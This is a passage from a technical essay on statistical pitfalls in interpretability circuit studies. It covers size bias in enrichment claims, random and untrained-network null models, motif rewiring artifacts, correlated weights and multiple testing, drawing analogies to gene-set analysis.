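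Mi and colleagues kept size and category from coinciding in their simulation. They assigned genes to 40 categories in order of length, then added random noise to the lengths so that neighbouring categories overlapped, which they say helped the regression converge. Their regression's outcome is category membership. With heads and MLP blocks as the categories, size would predict that outcome perfectly, and the size coefficient would grow without limit.

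Adding more component types doesn't solve the problem if each type has its own coefficient, because the coefficients already account for anything constant within a type, including size. A researcher could estimate *γ* from the other types and test only one, but this assumes that the others differ from each other only in size. The LoRA results from Sehanobish and Lovering suggest this assumption is unsafe. In Qwen2.5-3B, query, output and Down projections each have 7.1% of the adapter entries, yet they made up 2.9%, 11.1% and 19.1% of the top 10,000 on MATH.

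### Comparing types of the same size

Such pairs of types can still be useful, because size cannot explain a difference between them. Key and value projections have the same shape and read the same input. In Sehanobish and Lovering's main results, value entries were selected more often in every setting:

| Model and data | Key share of top 10,000 | Value share of top 10,000 | Value / key |
|---|---|---|---|
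| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 6.1% | 23.6% | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 8.5% | 29.2% | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 1.9% | 21.3% | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 2.4% | 39.2% | 16 |

Gate and Up are also equal in size, but the corresponding ratio of Gate to Up was only between 0.7 and 1.7. The number of entries therefore does not explain the preference for values over keys.

This comparison works only for component types that happen to be the same size, so it cannot compare whole MLP blocks with heads. Components of equal size can also have gradients of different scales.

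### Cutting components into equal-sized units

When component types differ in size, a researcher can divide the components into smaller units that are more alike. *Through the Looking Glass* comes closest to this among published circuit studies. It treats each MLP neuron and each value channel of a head as one component, because each contributes a single number multiplied by a fixed vector.

In Llama-3.2-3B, comparing neurons with head channels, instead of blocks with heads, reduces the size difference from 72-fold to about 1.1-fold. A neuron has 9,216 weights, and dividing a head's weights equally among its 128 channels gives 8,192 for each. The candidate pool would contain 229,376 neurons and 86,016 channels, so neurons would have a base rate of 73%.

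Dividing a head into individual channels is partly artificial because the channels all share the head's query and key weights. These weights determine which positions the head attends to.

The base rate also depends on how units are made comparable. A layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons and 768 value channels, so counting these as units gives MLPs a base rate of 80%. The attention and MLP blocks each write 768 numbers to the residual stream, so counting these output coordinates instead gives 50%. Counting weights gives 67%. The choice of unit can also change which units rank highest, as Arora and colleagues found when they compared neurons with output coordinates.

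A researcher who wants to keep heads whole could instead group neurons into blocks of similar size, such as 64 groups of 128 neurons in each Llama layer. The grouping would affect the scores, because positive and negative scores in the same group partly cancel. Such cancellation is common. Across 18 models, *Through the Looking Glass* found that the contributions pushing against the predicted token were typically seven times as large as the net contribution. Repeating the analysis with many random groupings would show how much the result depends on the grouping. Even then, the comparison would not be entirely fair, because training has shaped a head's channels to work with one attention pattern, and the neurons in a random group share nothing comparable.

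Using smaller units also changes the claim being tested. Enrichment among neurons would show that the method selects individual neurons more readily than individual channels, which does not imply that whole MLP blocks matter more than whole heads.

### Covariates that vary within a type

Another option is to replace size with a property that differs between components of the same type, such as the norm (overall magnitude) of a component's input, the norm of its gradient, or the number of later components that read its output.

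The number of readers is easy to separate from type. In GPT-2 small, it ranges from 143 for the first MLP block to 0 for the last, and from 144 for heads in the first layer to 1 for heads in the last. A regression could therefore estimate both effects. But after adjusting for readers, the coefficient for type would still include the difference in size, along with anything else that distinguishes blocks from heads. Since the number of readers falls steadily with depth, the adjustment could also remove a real preference for early layers.

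Gradient norm is more closely related to the suspected bias, but the two types may not overlap in it. Suppose that heads have norms between 1 and 5 and MLP blocks have norms between 20 and 40. No head is comparable with any block, so the answer depends on extending the fitted line between 5 and 20, where there are no data. Plotting gradient norm separately for each type would show the lack of overlap before anyone interprets the coefficients.

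The regression also assumes that the covariate means the same thing within types as between them. A large gradient may identify which heads the model uses for the task, but a difference in gradient between heads and blocks may mostly reflect size. A single slope would mix these two effects.

### Comparing models with different proportions

Size and type coincide within a model, but the ratio of MLP block size to head size differs between models. If size drives the selection of MLP blocks, the preference for them should be strongest in models where they are largest relative to heads. To check this, the next table gives odds ratios for Li and Subramani's average EAP-IG circuits at the 10% cut-off. The odds ratio compares an MLP block's odds of selection with a head's.

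| Model | MLP block weights / head weights | Odds ratio, ARC Challenge | Odds ratio, Boolean Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 36 | 170 | 270 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 72 | 18 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B | 91 | 55 | 67 |

The preference is strongest in Gemma, where the size ratio is lowest. The three models rank in the same order on ARC Challenge at the 20% cut-off, with odds ratios of 61, 12 and 39. Relative size therefore cannot be the main reason these models differ. It could still raise the odds in all three, because the models also differ in training data, depth and number of heads, and three models are too few to adjust for these differences.

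A better experiment would train models that differ only in MLP width, head width or the number of heads that share a value projection. Training comparable models is feasible at a small scale. *Through the Looking Glass* compares versions of a GPT-2-sized model that differ only in how their MLP neurons work. But of eight runs of the baseline model with different random seeds, three ended with clearly worse predictions than the other five, so each design would need several runs.

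Even a controlled experiment would not completely isolate the effect of size. A model with narrower MLP blocks may learn to do more of its computation in attention. If the method then selected fewer MLP blocks, the cause could be a weaker size bias, a real shift in function, or both.

### Comparing components of one type

A researcher can avoid the size difference by comparing components only with others of the same type. All MLP blocks in Llama-3.2-3B are equally large, so size cannot explain why a method keeps one block and drops another. The comparison can show which MLP blocks matter most, but not whether MLPs matter more than heads. It also works only if the circuit leaves out some blocks, and the Addition circuits in this model contain all 28. Layers can differ in other ways, such as how many later components read their output and the scale of the residual stream.

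*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) makes a comparison of this kind in five Pythia models. It compares the overlap between circuits from the same band of inputs with the overlap between circuits from different bands, separately for attention, MLP and residual-stream components. Overlap was higher within a band for every component type. In Pythia-160m, for example, the Jaccard index for attention was 0.478 within bands and 0.440 between them. Size cannot produce this difference, because it is the same for both sets of circuits.

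Comparing these gaps across types runs into the original problem again, because a type that a method almost always selects has little room to vary, whatever its role. In Pythia-70m, residual-stream components already overlap by 0.971 between bands, so their gap could be at most 0.029, while the attention gap is 0.042. The paper describes attention as having the largest gap, although the gap for residual-stream components is larger in two of the five models.

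Comparing tasks is another way to hold size constant. In the regression, if *γ* is the same for two tasks, the difference between their estimates of *β* + *γ*(*s*ₘ − *s*ₕ) equals the difference in *β*. In Gemma 2 2B, the odds ratio for MLP blocks under EAP-IG is about 670 on IOI and 170 on ARC Challenge. With equal *γ*, this would suggest that IOI relies more on MLP blocks, relative to heads, than ARC Challenge does.

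The two attribution methods disagree about this, however. These are the shares of MLP blocks in the consensus circuits of Gemma 2 2B:

| Task | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 95% | 19% |
| ARC Challenge | 83% | 53% |

Under RelP, ARC Challenge has by far the larger share. All four circuits come from the same model with the same component sizes, so for at least one method, the way scores depend on size or type must vary by task. A weighting function estimated for one method would not be valid for another, and a claim about how two tasks differ should hold under both methods.

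### When a correction removes a real effect

Even if a researcher could separate every covariate from type, adjusting for some of them would be a mistake. The right choice depends on whether a covariate is a confounder, like gene length in RNA-seq, or a mediator, which is a step through which a real effect occurs. Gradient scale can be either, because two routes lead through it:

- Component type → size → gradient scale → selection
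- Component type → role in the task → gradient scale → selection

The first route would operate on any task, so size is a confounder for a claim about a type's role in one particular task. In the second route, the component has a large gradient because the task depends on it, so gradient scale is a mediator. Adjusting for size blocks only the first route, while adjusting for gradient scale blocks both and can therefore remove a real effect. GOseq carries the same risk if gene length has a real biological effect.

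Sehanobish and Lovering's results show how much an adjustment could remove. Their *Ŝ* score depends on the size and sign consistency of an entry's gradients, both of which they measured in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH. Sign consistency is the average fraction of examples on which an entry's gradient has its more common sign.

| Projection | Average gradient size | Sign consistency |
|---|---|---|
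| Value | 0.042 | 0.780 |
| Up | 0.013 | 0.785 |
| Gate | 0.010 | 0.792 |

Value projections stand out only in gradient size, so dividing each score by the entry's typical gradient size would remove nearly all of their advantage. The undivided scores are still appropriate for choosing which entries to train, because a large gradient is a reason to expect that training an entry will help. But a claim that the original model uses its value projections more than its other weights needs stronger evidence.

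Part of the gradient scale is arbitrary. Suppose we double all the value weights in this model and halve all the output projection weights. The two changes cancel, so the model gives the same outputs. But the gradients for the adapter's value entries would halve, from 0.042 to 0.021, and those for its output entries would double, from 0.021 to 0.042. Output projections would then have the largest gradients. Scores that multiply each weight by its gradient would stay the same, because the changes in weight and gradient cancel.

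A compromise is to adjust for gradient scale on unrelated text. This would account for size and for arbitrary scaling while preserving what is specific to the task. It resembles using only the reads from untreated samples to correct a gene test. Sehanobish and Lovering's results for the general instructions in Alpaca allow a rough version of this comparison:

| Model | Value share, Alpaca | Value share, MATH | Value share, GSM8K |
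|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.3% | 23.6% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.9% | 21.3% | 39.2% |

Value projections make up less of the selection for mathematics than for general instructions (Alpaca). Their excess therefore seems to be a general feature of fine-tuning these models rather than specific to mathematics. The comparison is approximate because the Alpaca figures average over both scoring methods and several random starting values of the adapter.

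This baseline can also overcorrect. Li and Subramani found three attention heads that appear in all six of Llama-3.2-3B's consensus circuits. One directs 7.9 times as much attention to the marker at the start of the text as to the body of the prompt. If that head has large gradients on any text, the adjustment would make it look unremarkable, even if every task depends on it.

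## Comparisons with random circuits and untrained networks

Researchers can also test an overrepresentation claim by comparing the circuit with random circuits, or with what the same method finds in an untrained network. Each comparison uses a different null model, so the claim can pass one test and fail another.

### Competitive and self-contained tests

*Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets* (Goeman and Bühlmann, 2007) divides tests of gene sets into two kinds. Competitive tests, such as the hypergeometric test, check whether the genes in a set respond to a treatment more often than the genes outside it, while self-contained tests check whether any gene in the set responds.

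Claims of overrepresentation in circuits are competitive. A competitive test would check whether a task depends on MLP blocks more often than on attention heads, while a self-contained test would check only whether it depends on any MLP block.

Self-contained tests usually produce significant results more easily, because a single responding gene makes their null hypothesis false. *On the influence of several factors on pathway enrichment analysis* reviews comparisons of gene-set methods that also found self-contained tests more powerful. But Goeman and Bühlmann warn that these tests can be too powerful. When researchers compare cancerous with normal tissue, for example, almost every gene set may be significant. The same would probably happen with transformers, since removing all the MLP blocks would harm performance on almost any task.

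A competitive test compares a set with everything outside it, so it can't test the set of all genes, for example. The results for different sets also depend on each other. If a method always keeps the top 10% of nodes, MLP blocks can become less enriched just because more heads have high scores.

### Testing six published circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) developed five tests and applied them to six circuits. Two came from Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights, so the correct circuit is known. Two were from small attention-only models, one for induction and one for predicting the next argument name in a Python docstring (a function's built-in documentation). The other two were GPT-2 small's circuits for IOI and for the greater-than task, in which the model completes a range of years.

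The tests set these requirements:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it usually does.
- Sufficiency: the circuit should match the full model more closely than at least 90% of random circuits do.
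- Partial necessity: removing the circuit should do more damage than removing a random circuit at least 90% of the time.

The equivalence and independence tests use a fixed standard, as self-contained tests do, while the other three are competitive. For sufficiency and partial necessity, Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits. At their 5% significance level, the real circuit has to beat at least 96 of them.

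| Test | Tracr (both) | Induction | IOI | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Independence | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Minimality | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| Partial necessity, random circuits from outside the circuit | Not reported | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Partial necessity, random circuits from the whole model | Not reported | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

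The docstring circuit's minimality result is unclear. The main text lists it as a pass, but according to an appendix, fewer than half of the circuit's edges differed significantly from the random ones. The induction circuit's pass on independence is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a circuit passes when the data show no significant dependence, and with only 40 sequences, the test could have missed a weak one.

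In tests of sufficiency, the docstring and induction circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 30% of the model's edges. The IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the edges, but this test is easier than it sounds because even a random circuit that large will probably omit some edges the task needs. If a task needs 50 particular edges, a random 90% of the edges will include all 50 only about 0.5% of the time.

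Shi and colleagues conclude that the four circuits from trained models fall short of the ideal but are far from random. They also found a problem with using damage as a measure. In GPT-2, replacing every edge's activation with its value from an altered prompt did less damage than replacing only the activations in the IOI or greater-than circuit. The problem disappeared when they set the activations to zero instead.

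When testing minimality, Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges, and about 20% of the IOI circuit's, with little effect on faithfulness. A component type's share of such a circuit may therefore depend heavily on edges that are unnecessary for the task.

### The mix of components in the random circuits

Shi and colleagues built their random circuits from paths. A random walk starts at the embedding and moves forward through the network until it reaches the output. The procedure adds such paths until the circuit has at least the chosen number of edges. This controls the size of the circuit but not its mix of heads and MLP blocks. (The induction and docstring models have no MLP blocks, so the mix is not an issue there.)

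In GPT-2 small, the walk itself would visit some components more often than others. If every outgoing edge is equally likely at each step, a path would visit the first layer only 8% of the time but the last layer 97%, because many edges skip layers. A head in the last layer has two outgoing edges, one to the MLP block in its layer and one to the output, so half of all paths would pass through the last MLP block. Each of the other 11 MLP blocks would be on fewer than 3% of paths.

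A real circuit could beat random circuits of the same size because it includes early MLP blocks that almost any task needs. That result would show that the circuit is not an arbitrary part of the network, but not that its edges are specific to the task.

### What each random draw can test

Li and Subramani's matched controls address this problem, but they can't test overrepresentation because they have the same mix of types as the circuit. In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 units were type A, and the circuit kept 100 units, 30 of them type A. Every type-matched control also has exactly 30 type A units, so the p-value for overrepresentation is 1 whatever the method selected. These controls can only test whether the circuit's units matter more than other units of the same types.

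The table compares four ways of drawing random circuits for this example:

| Draw | What it holds fixed | Expected type A units | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Number of units | 10.0 | The method keeps type A units more often than others |
| Size-weighted (*w* = 3) | Number of units and an assumed effect of size | 23.4 | It keeps them more often than their size predicts |
| Layer-matched | Number of units in each layer | 10.0 | It keeps them more often than their depth predicts |
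| Type-matched | Number of units of each type | 30.0 | The particular units in the circuit matter to the task |

Matching by layer doesn't change the expected number of MLP blocks in a standard transformer, because heads and MLP blocks each make up the same fraction of every layer. It can make a large difference for edges. In GPT-2 small, 27% of the candidate edges that enter the first layer lead to its MLP block, compared with 3% in the twelfth layer. Suppose a circuit has 100 edges, 20 entering the first layer and 80 entering the twelfth, and eight of them lead to MLP blocks. A uniform draw of 100 candidate edges would include about 3.1 that lead to MLP blocks, which gives an enrichment of 2.6. A layer-matched draw would include about 7.6, which reduces the enrichment to about 1.05.

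Matching random circuits by both component type and layer is stricter still. A layer has only one MLP block, so every random circuit would contain the same MLP blocks as the real one. The comparison could therefore test which attention heads matter, but not which MLP blocks do.

Random controls drawn only from outside the circuit are suitable for comparing its effect with that of other components, but they distort a test of composition. In the example, 70 of the 900 units outside the circuit are of type A, so a random draw of 100 would include about 7.8 on average, instead of 10 from the full pool. The apparent enrichment would rise from 3.0 to 3.9.

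### Explanations of untrained networks

Comparing a circuit with random circuits can show that its composition is unusual, but not what the method would have selected if there were no real circuit to find. Researchers can test that by running the whole method on a network that has not learned the task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies in which many kinds of methods, including image saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and circuit discovery, gave plausible results on random networks.

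Its BERT experiment ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the untrained network and averaged each sentence's token vectors at every layer. It then correlated the vectors' principal components, the directions in which they vary most, with whether the review was positive. After correcting for the number of tests, probably none of the correlations would be significant. But a probe, a simple classifier trained on the vectors, predicted sentiment better than chance. Random layers don't erase all the information about which words a sentence contains, and the probe can use what remains.

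The paper proposes comparing the result with those from *B* randomised networks:

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1).

The test, run with 100 randomised networks, changed the conclusions of three probing experiments. Probes on every layer of trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomised versions. When the probes identified parts of speech, only those on BERT's middle layers did better than probes on the randomised networks. In the third experiment, probes on the language model Pythia-160m predicted the coordinates of places from their names, and everything except the embeddings was randomised for the comparison. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, while probes on the output of the random layers explained about 38%. Probes on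 the trained model's final layers did significantly better than those on the random layers, so training had added some geographical information.

The same formula would work for composition, with the enrichment ratio as the score. To test LayerNorm's 7.9-fold enrichment in GPT-2, a researcher could train the same masks on 20 randomised networks. The p-value would be 1/21 (4.8%) if none of them reached 7.9, and 4/21 (19%) if three did. Wei and colleagues' published results for untrained speech encoders don't include the composition figures this test needs.

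### Choosing what to randomise

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several null models besides a fully random network. For a claim about composition, they would answer different questions:

| Null model | What it preserves | Question about enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Architecture and component sizes | Do the architecture and method produce it without any learning? |
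| One block random | The rest of the trained network | Does it depend on what that block learned? |
| Random rotation of the vectors at one layer | Lengths and angles | Does it depend on the directions that later components read? |
| Shuffled labels | The whole trained network | Does it depend on the correct answers? |
| Partly trained network | Architecture and early learning | Did it appear before the network learned the task? |

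Faithfulness can be hard to measure in a fully random network. The network's outputs barely favor correct answers, so the full network and the empty circuit may have nearly the same score. The difference between these scores is the denominator of the faithfulness formula, and when it is close to zero, small changes in the circuit can produce very large changes in faithfulness.

Shuffling labels avoids some of these problems but tests a narrow null hypothesis. Goeman and Bühlmann describe a similar test that counts how many significant genes belong to a set, then recounts after shuffling which subjects received the treatment. Its null hypothesis is that no gene responds to the treatment, and its error rate is unknown if some do. For circuits, shuffling labels shows what to expect if neither heads nor MLP blocks matter to the task, but not what to expect if both matter equally.

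This limitation is serious for size bias, which may appear only when there is a real effect to detect. Length bias in RNA-seq behaves this way, so shuffling the samples would not reveal it. Attribution scores could behave similarly. If shuffling the labels made the signs of the units' scores random, the score of an MLP block in Llama-3.2-3B would be about eight times a head's. On the real task the signs might agree more often, which could raise the ratio to as much as 64. Enrichment above the shuffled baseline could therefore still come from size.

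### When several circuits work equally well

A circuit that beats a random network may still not be the only explanation of the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example in which two nodes, A and B, each copy the same input (0 or 1), and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Three circuits reproduce the output perfectly: A alone, B alone, and both together.

Suppose that A is an attention head and B is an MLP block. The circuit could then be all attention, all MLP or half of each, depending on which circuit the method happened to return. Choosing the smallest circuit would still leave two options, one all attention and the other all MLP.

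In this example, more interventions can show which circuit is correct. If the input is 0 and a researcher sets B to 1, the output changes to 1, which the circuit containing only A would not predict. Intervening on A rules out the circuit containing only B in the same way, so only the circuit with both nodes remains. In a large network, researchers may not find interventions that rule out all but one circuit. The paper recommends reporting all the equally good explanations in such cases. For claims about composition, this would mean giving the range of shares across those circuits.

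### Motifs in 99 attribution graphs

The choice of null model also affects claims about how a circuit's parts are connected. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues study these connections with attribution graphs. To make one, they replace a model's MLPs with a more interpretable substitute and trace how the substitute's features influence each other and the output. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) introduces circuit-motifs, a tool by Michael J. Kenney that counts small wiring patterns, called motifs, in these graphs.

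Kenney applied the tool to 99 graphs for tasks such as arithmetic, factual recall and creative writing. For each graph, he compared the counts of all 16 possible three-node patterns with those in 1,000 randomly rewired versions. A pattern's z-score is its count minus the average count in the rewired versions, divided by the standard deviation of those counts.

| Pattern | Average z-score | Result |
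|---|---|---|
| Feedforward loop (A → B, B → C and A → C) | +25.7 | Enriched in all graphs |
| Chain (A → B → C) | +19.8 | Enriched in 97% of graphs |
| Five patterns with two-way edges | −15 to −17 | Depleted in 99–100% of graphs |

Three-node cycles were also depleted in 98% of graphs, and none of the 99 graphs contained any.

Kenney describes the rewiring as preserving each node's number of incoming and outgoing edges and keeping every edge pointed towards later layers. Graphs rewired this way can't contain cycles or two-way edges, so the real graphs could not have fewer of them than the random ones. The negative z-scores for these patterns therefore imply that the rewiring did not fully enforce edge direction.

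This would also inflate the score for feedforward loops. In a graph without cycles, any three nodes that are all connected to each other form a feedforward loop. If the edges can point either way, some of these triangles become cycles or contain two-way edges instead.

A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. One of Kenney's graphs, for a prompt asking how to make a bomb, has 69 nodes and 876 edges. A random graph of this size would contain about 2,700 feedforward loops on average if all edges pointed forward, but about 1,100 if they could point in either direction. Comparing the two would suggest a 2.5-fold enrichment even though both graphs are random. Preserving the number of edges into and out of each node would reduce this difference, because early nodes would still have mostly outgoing edges. Measuring the remaining bias would require repeating the analysis.

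*People, Places & Things* (2026), a study of research and development programmes, discusses the same problem in citation networks. Its random graphs did not fully preserve chronological order, so they could contain more cycles than the real networks. Removing those cycles could also remove more citations from the random graphs, which would inflate the z-scores of citation clusters. Its rewiring kept the number and type of nodes fixed, so, like a type-matched control, it could test how the nodes were connected but not the mix of node types.

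Chen, Matejek and colleagues point out that many copies of a motif can share the same nodes and edges. For example, ten fully connected nodes in a graph without cycles contain 120 feedforward loops but only 45 edges. A high motif count can therefore come from one dense region instead of a pattern that recurs throughout the network.

The z-scores also grew with the size of the graph. The rank correlation between the feedforward-loop score and the number of edges was 0.86. Kenney therefore rescaled each graph's 16 scores to have the same overall magnitude, which removed the correlation. The rescaled profiles were similar for every type of task. This similarity could reflect how the models compute, but it could also arise because all attribution graphs run forward and Kenney used the same rewiring procedure for each one.

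## Correlated weights and multiple tests

A p-value depends on how many independent observations the test assumes. The hypergeometric test treats every weight as a separate observation, so in a circuit with millions of weights, almost any departure from the base rate is statistically significant. Suppose a circuit in GPT-2 small contains 4 million weights, and its MLP share is 0.1 percentage points above the base rate of 66.6%. The enrichment ratio is only 1.0015, but the p-value is about 0.000007.

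### The variance inflation factor

Gene-set tests have the same problem because genes in a set often respond together. Wu and Smyth (2012) introduced Camera, a competitive test that estimates this correlation and adjusts for it.

Take *m* scores with variance *σ*² and an average pairwise correlation of *ρ*. The variance of their sum has *m* variance terms and *m*(*m* − 1) covariance terms, which average *ρσ*². The variance of their mean is therefore

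(*σ*²/*m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*].

The part in square brackets is the variance inflation factor (VIF). Dividing *m* by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent scores that would give an equally precise mean. The effective sample size cannot exceed 1/*ρ*, however large *m* becomes.

*A comparative study of topology-based pathway enrichment analysis methods* gives the full CAMERA statistic. For *N* genes and a pooled standard deviation *s*, it is equivalent to

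(mean score in the set − mean score outside it) / (*s* × √(VIF/*m* + 1/(*N* − *m*))).

Even a small correlation can cause many false positives. Wu and Smyth simulated 10,000 genes, none of which responded to the treatment, and gave the 100 genes in the test set a correlation of 0.05. At a nominal 5% level, four older tests found the set significant in 37% to 42% of the simulations, while Wu and Smyth's test did so in just under 5%. The formula gives a VIF of 5.95, so the standard error is 2.4 times as large as the older tests assume, and about 42% of their results should pass the usual threshold.

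The next table shows the formula applied to the LayerNorm result in GPT-2. Ge and colleagues' mask kept about 14,200 of 38,400 LayerNorm parameters, compared with an expected 1,800.

| Average correlation | VIF | Effective number of parameters | Excess in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 38,400 | 300 |
| 0.001 | 39 | 975 | 48 |
| 0.01 | 385 | 100 | 15 |
| 0.04 | 1,537 | 25 | 7.7 |
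| 0.1 | 3,841 | 10 | 4.8 |

GPT-2 small has 25 LayerNorms. If each one's parameters always entered or left the circuit together, independently of the other LayerNorms, the correlation would be 0.04. The excess would still be large, although the normal approximation is rough with so few effective observations. The invented MLP excess is much more sensitive to correlation, falling from 4.3 standard deviations to about 0.01 at a correlation of 0.01.

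### Estimating the correlation

The value of 0.01 comes from gene analysis, not from measurements of neural network weights. *RNA-seq analysis is easy as 1-2-3 with limma, Glimma and edgeR* gives it as the default in the limma software, which can also estimate the correlation from the data. According to RDocumentation's *limma (version 3.28.14)*, estimating the correlation controls the error rate rigorously, while the preset value is a compromise that ranks biologically interpretable sets higher.

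For circuits, a researcher could estimate the VIF by repeating the search and measuring how much the number of selected weights of one type varies. If the number of LayerNorm parameters would have a standard deviation of 41 under independent selection but had one of 400 across repeated searches, the VIF would be about 95 and the average correlation about 0.0025. This calculation assumes that every weight is equally likely to be selected. *Quantitative set analysis for gene expression* reports that a similar assumption in CAMERA, equal variances within a set, fails for most gene sets. The assumption of equal selection chances would probably fail for circuits too, since some weights enter nearly every circuit and others almost none.

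Adjusting for correlation can also hide real effects. *Recurrent functional misinterpretation of RNA-seq data caused by sample-specific gene length bias* applied CAMERA to seven datasets in which a test that assumed independence had found both a true and a false gene set. CAMERA removed the false set in all seven datasets but missed the true set in two of them.

### What counts as a replicate

The variance inflation factor corrects for correlation among weights, but it cannot turn one network into several. A replicate should be an independent repetition of whatever the claim generalises over:

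| Claim | Replicate |
|---|---|
| In this network, the method keeps early heads more often than late ones | A head |
| On this task, the method usually selects more MLP blocks than expected from this network | A circuit from a new sample of prompts and, for masks, new starting values |
| Networks with this design and training data develop MLP-heavy circuits | A training run |
| Transformers in general do so | An independently developed model |

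Heads in the same layer may still be correlated, so the number of heads is an upper limit on the effective sample size.

Li and Subramani studied five models, but two were instruction-tuned versions of others, which leaves three independently trained models. If each were equally likely to show an excess or a deficit of MLP blocks, all three would show an excess 12.5% of the time, compared with 3.1% for five independent models. Using 1,000 prompts per task makes each model's result more precise but does not increase the number of independent models.

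### How much circuits vary

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated circuit discovery on IOI, subject-verb agreement and the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In one experiment, they created 100 bootstrap datasets by drawing prompts from the original dataset with replacement, and ran EAP-IG on each. In others, they generated new datasets or paraphrased the prompts.

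| What changed | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.561 | 44% |
| New dataset | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Circuit error is the fraction of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. New datasets would normally vary at least as much as resamples of one dataset, so differences in size or content may explain part of the gap between the first two rows.

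Two circuits of equal size with a Jaccard index of 0.561 share 72% of their edges. A type's share of the edges could move by 28 percentage points if the other 28% all changed type, but it would not move if every edge in the circuit were replaced by one of the same type. The Jaccard index can't show whether a composition claim is stable, so researchers should report how much the share varies. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a minimum average index of 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples for calling a circuit stable, but its composition might be stable at a lower index.

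The method's settings can matter even more than the prompts. For the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama, two versions of EAP-IG returned circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared only three edges (Jaccard index 0.086). For IOI in the same model, the circuits had between 3 and 12 edges. In a circuit of seven edges, replacing one changes a type's share by up to 14 percentage points. The IOI circuits also disagreed with the full model on 69% to 82% of prompts, so their composition is weak evidence of how the model performs the task.

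### Dissimilar circuits that perform equally well

Some of this variation could be noise around a single correct circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* tests this by using DiscoGP to find one circuit, then searching again with a penalty on reusing its edges. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that both achieved 100% accuracy with all other edges set to zero. They shared 96 edges, for a Jaccard index of 4.1%.

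Two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46 edges. The actual circuits shared twice as many despite the penalty, although the paper describes this overlap as close to chance.

In another experiment, 20 searches from different random starting values, without the overlap penalty, found circuits averaging 987 edges. Only 20 edges appeared in all of them. Appearing in all 20 circuits is a strict standard, because an edge with a 90% chance of selection in each search would meet it only 12% of the time. The circuits covered 6,560 different edges, while 20 random circuits of the same size would cover about 15,000. The searches therefore tended to select from the same parts of the network.

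Pairs of IOI circuits differed in how their edges were distributed across layers. In the pair with the least overlap, the number of edges entering MLP blocks differed substantially in the middle layers. A claim that IOI relies on MLP blocks at a particular depth could therefore be true of one accurate circuit but not another. Node overlap was much higher than edge overlap, so claims about which components take part may be more stable than claims about the connections between them.

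*All Circuits Lead to Rome* also reports an IOI circuit with only three edges and 86.7% accuracy. One of the three edges (33%) enters an MLP block, compared with 3.1% of all candidate edges, so the enrichment ratio is about 11. But three random edges would include at least one such edge 9% of the time.

### Different structures without different mechanisms

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* examines whether circuits with different structures also work differently. The task was to copy a token from earlier in the prompt. In four conditions, the tokens came from different bands of training-data frequency, and a fifth condition mixed the bands. The researchers made three independent datasets for each condition and ran Conmy and colleagues' algorithm on five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

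Pairs of circuits from the same condition had an average Jaccard index between 0.385 and 0.795, depending on the model. Pairs from different conditions averaged 0.013 to 0.032 lower. Bootstrap intervals for all five differences excluded zero, but they are too narrow if the resampling treated pairs as independent, because each of a model's 15 circuits appears in 14 of the 105 pairs.

These structural differences had little effect on function. Edges found in only one condition, when added to the edges common to all five, improved accuracy on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on their own. Only 1% to 2% of the condition-specific edges appeared consistently across the three datasets. When MLP blocks make up different shares of two tasks' circuits, the difference is therefore meaningful only if it exceeds the variation between repeated searches on one task. Even then, a transfer test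 like this one is needed to show that the extra components do something specific to the task.

The paper also claims that 75% to 93% of the condition-specific edges are attention edges. Its edge counts match a graph in which each head is a single node. In that graph, heads receive 85% to 94% of all candidate edges and send the same fraction. Relative to this base rate, attention edges are not clearly overrepresented.

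### Counting the tests

A study can test far more hypotheses than its main table shows. Li and Subramani's six tasks, five models and two attribution methods give 60 combinations. Testing three component types at four cut-offs for each combination makes 720 tests, of which about 36 would be significant at the 5% level if there were no real effects. Testing each of 30 layers separately would raise the total to 21,600 tests.

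Many of these tests overlap. If there are only three component types, their shares add up to 1, so any two determine the third. A circuit at the 10% cut-off contains the whole circuit at the 1% cut-off if both come from the same ranking. EAP-IG and RelP often select different components, however, so the two attribution methods test different things. The overlaps change how corrections for multiple testing behave, but a researcher who tries all 720 tests and reports the best one has still made 720 attempts.

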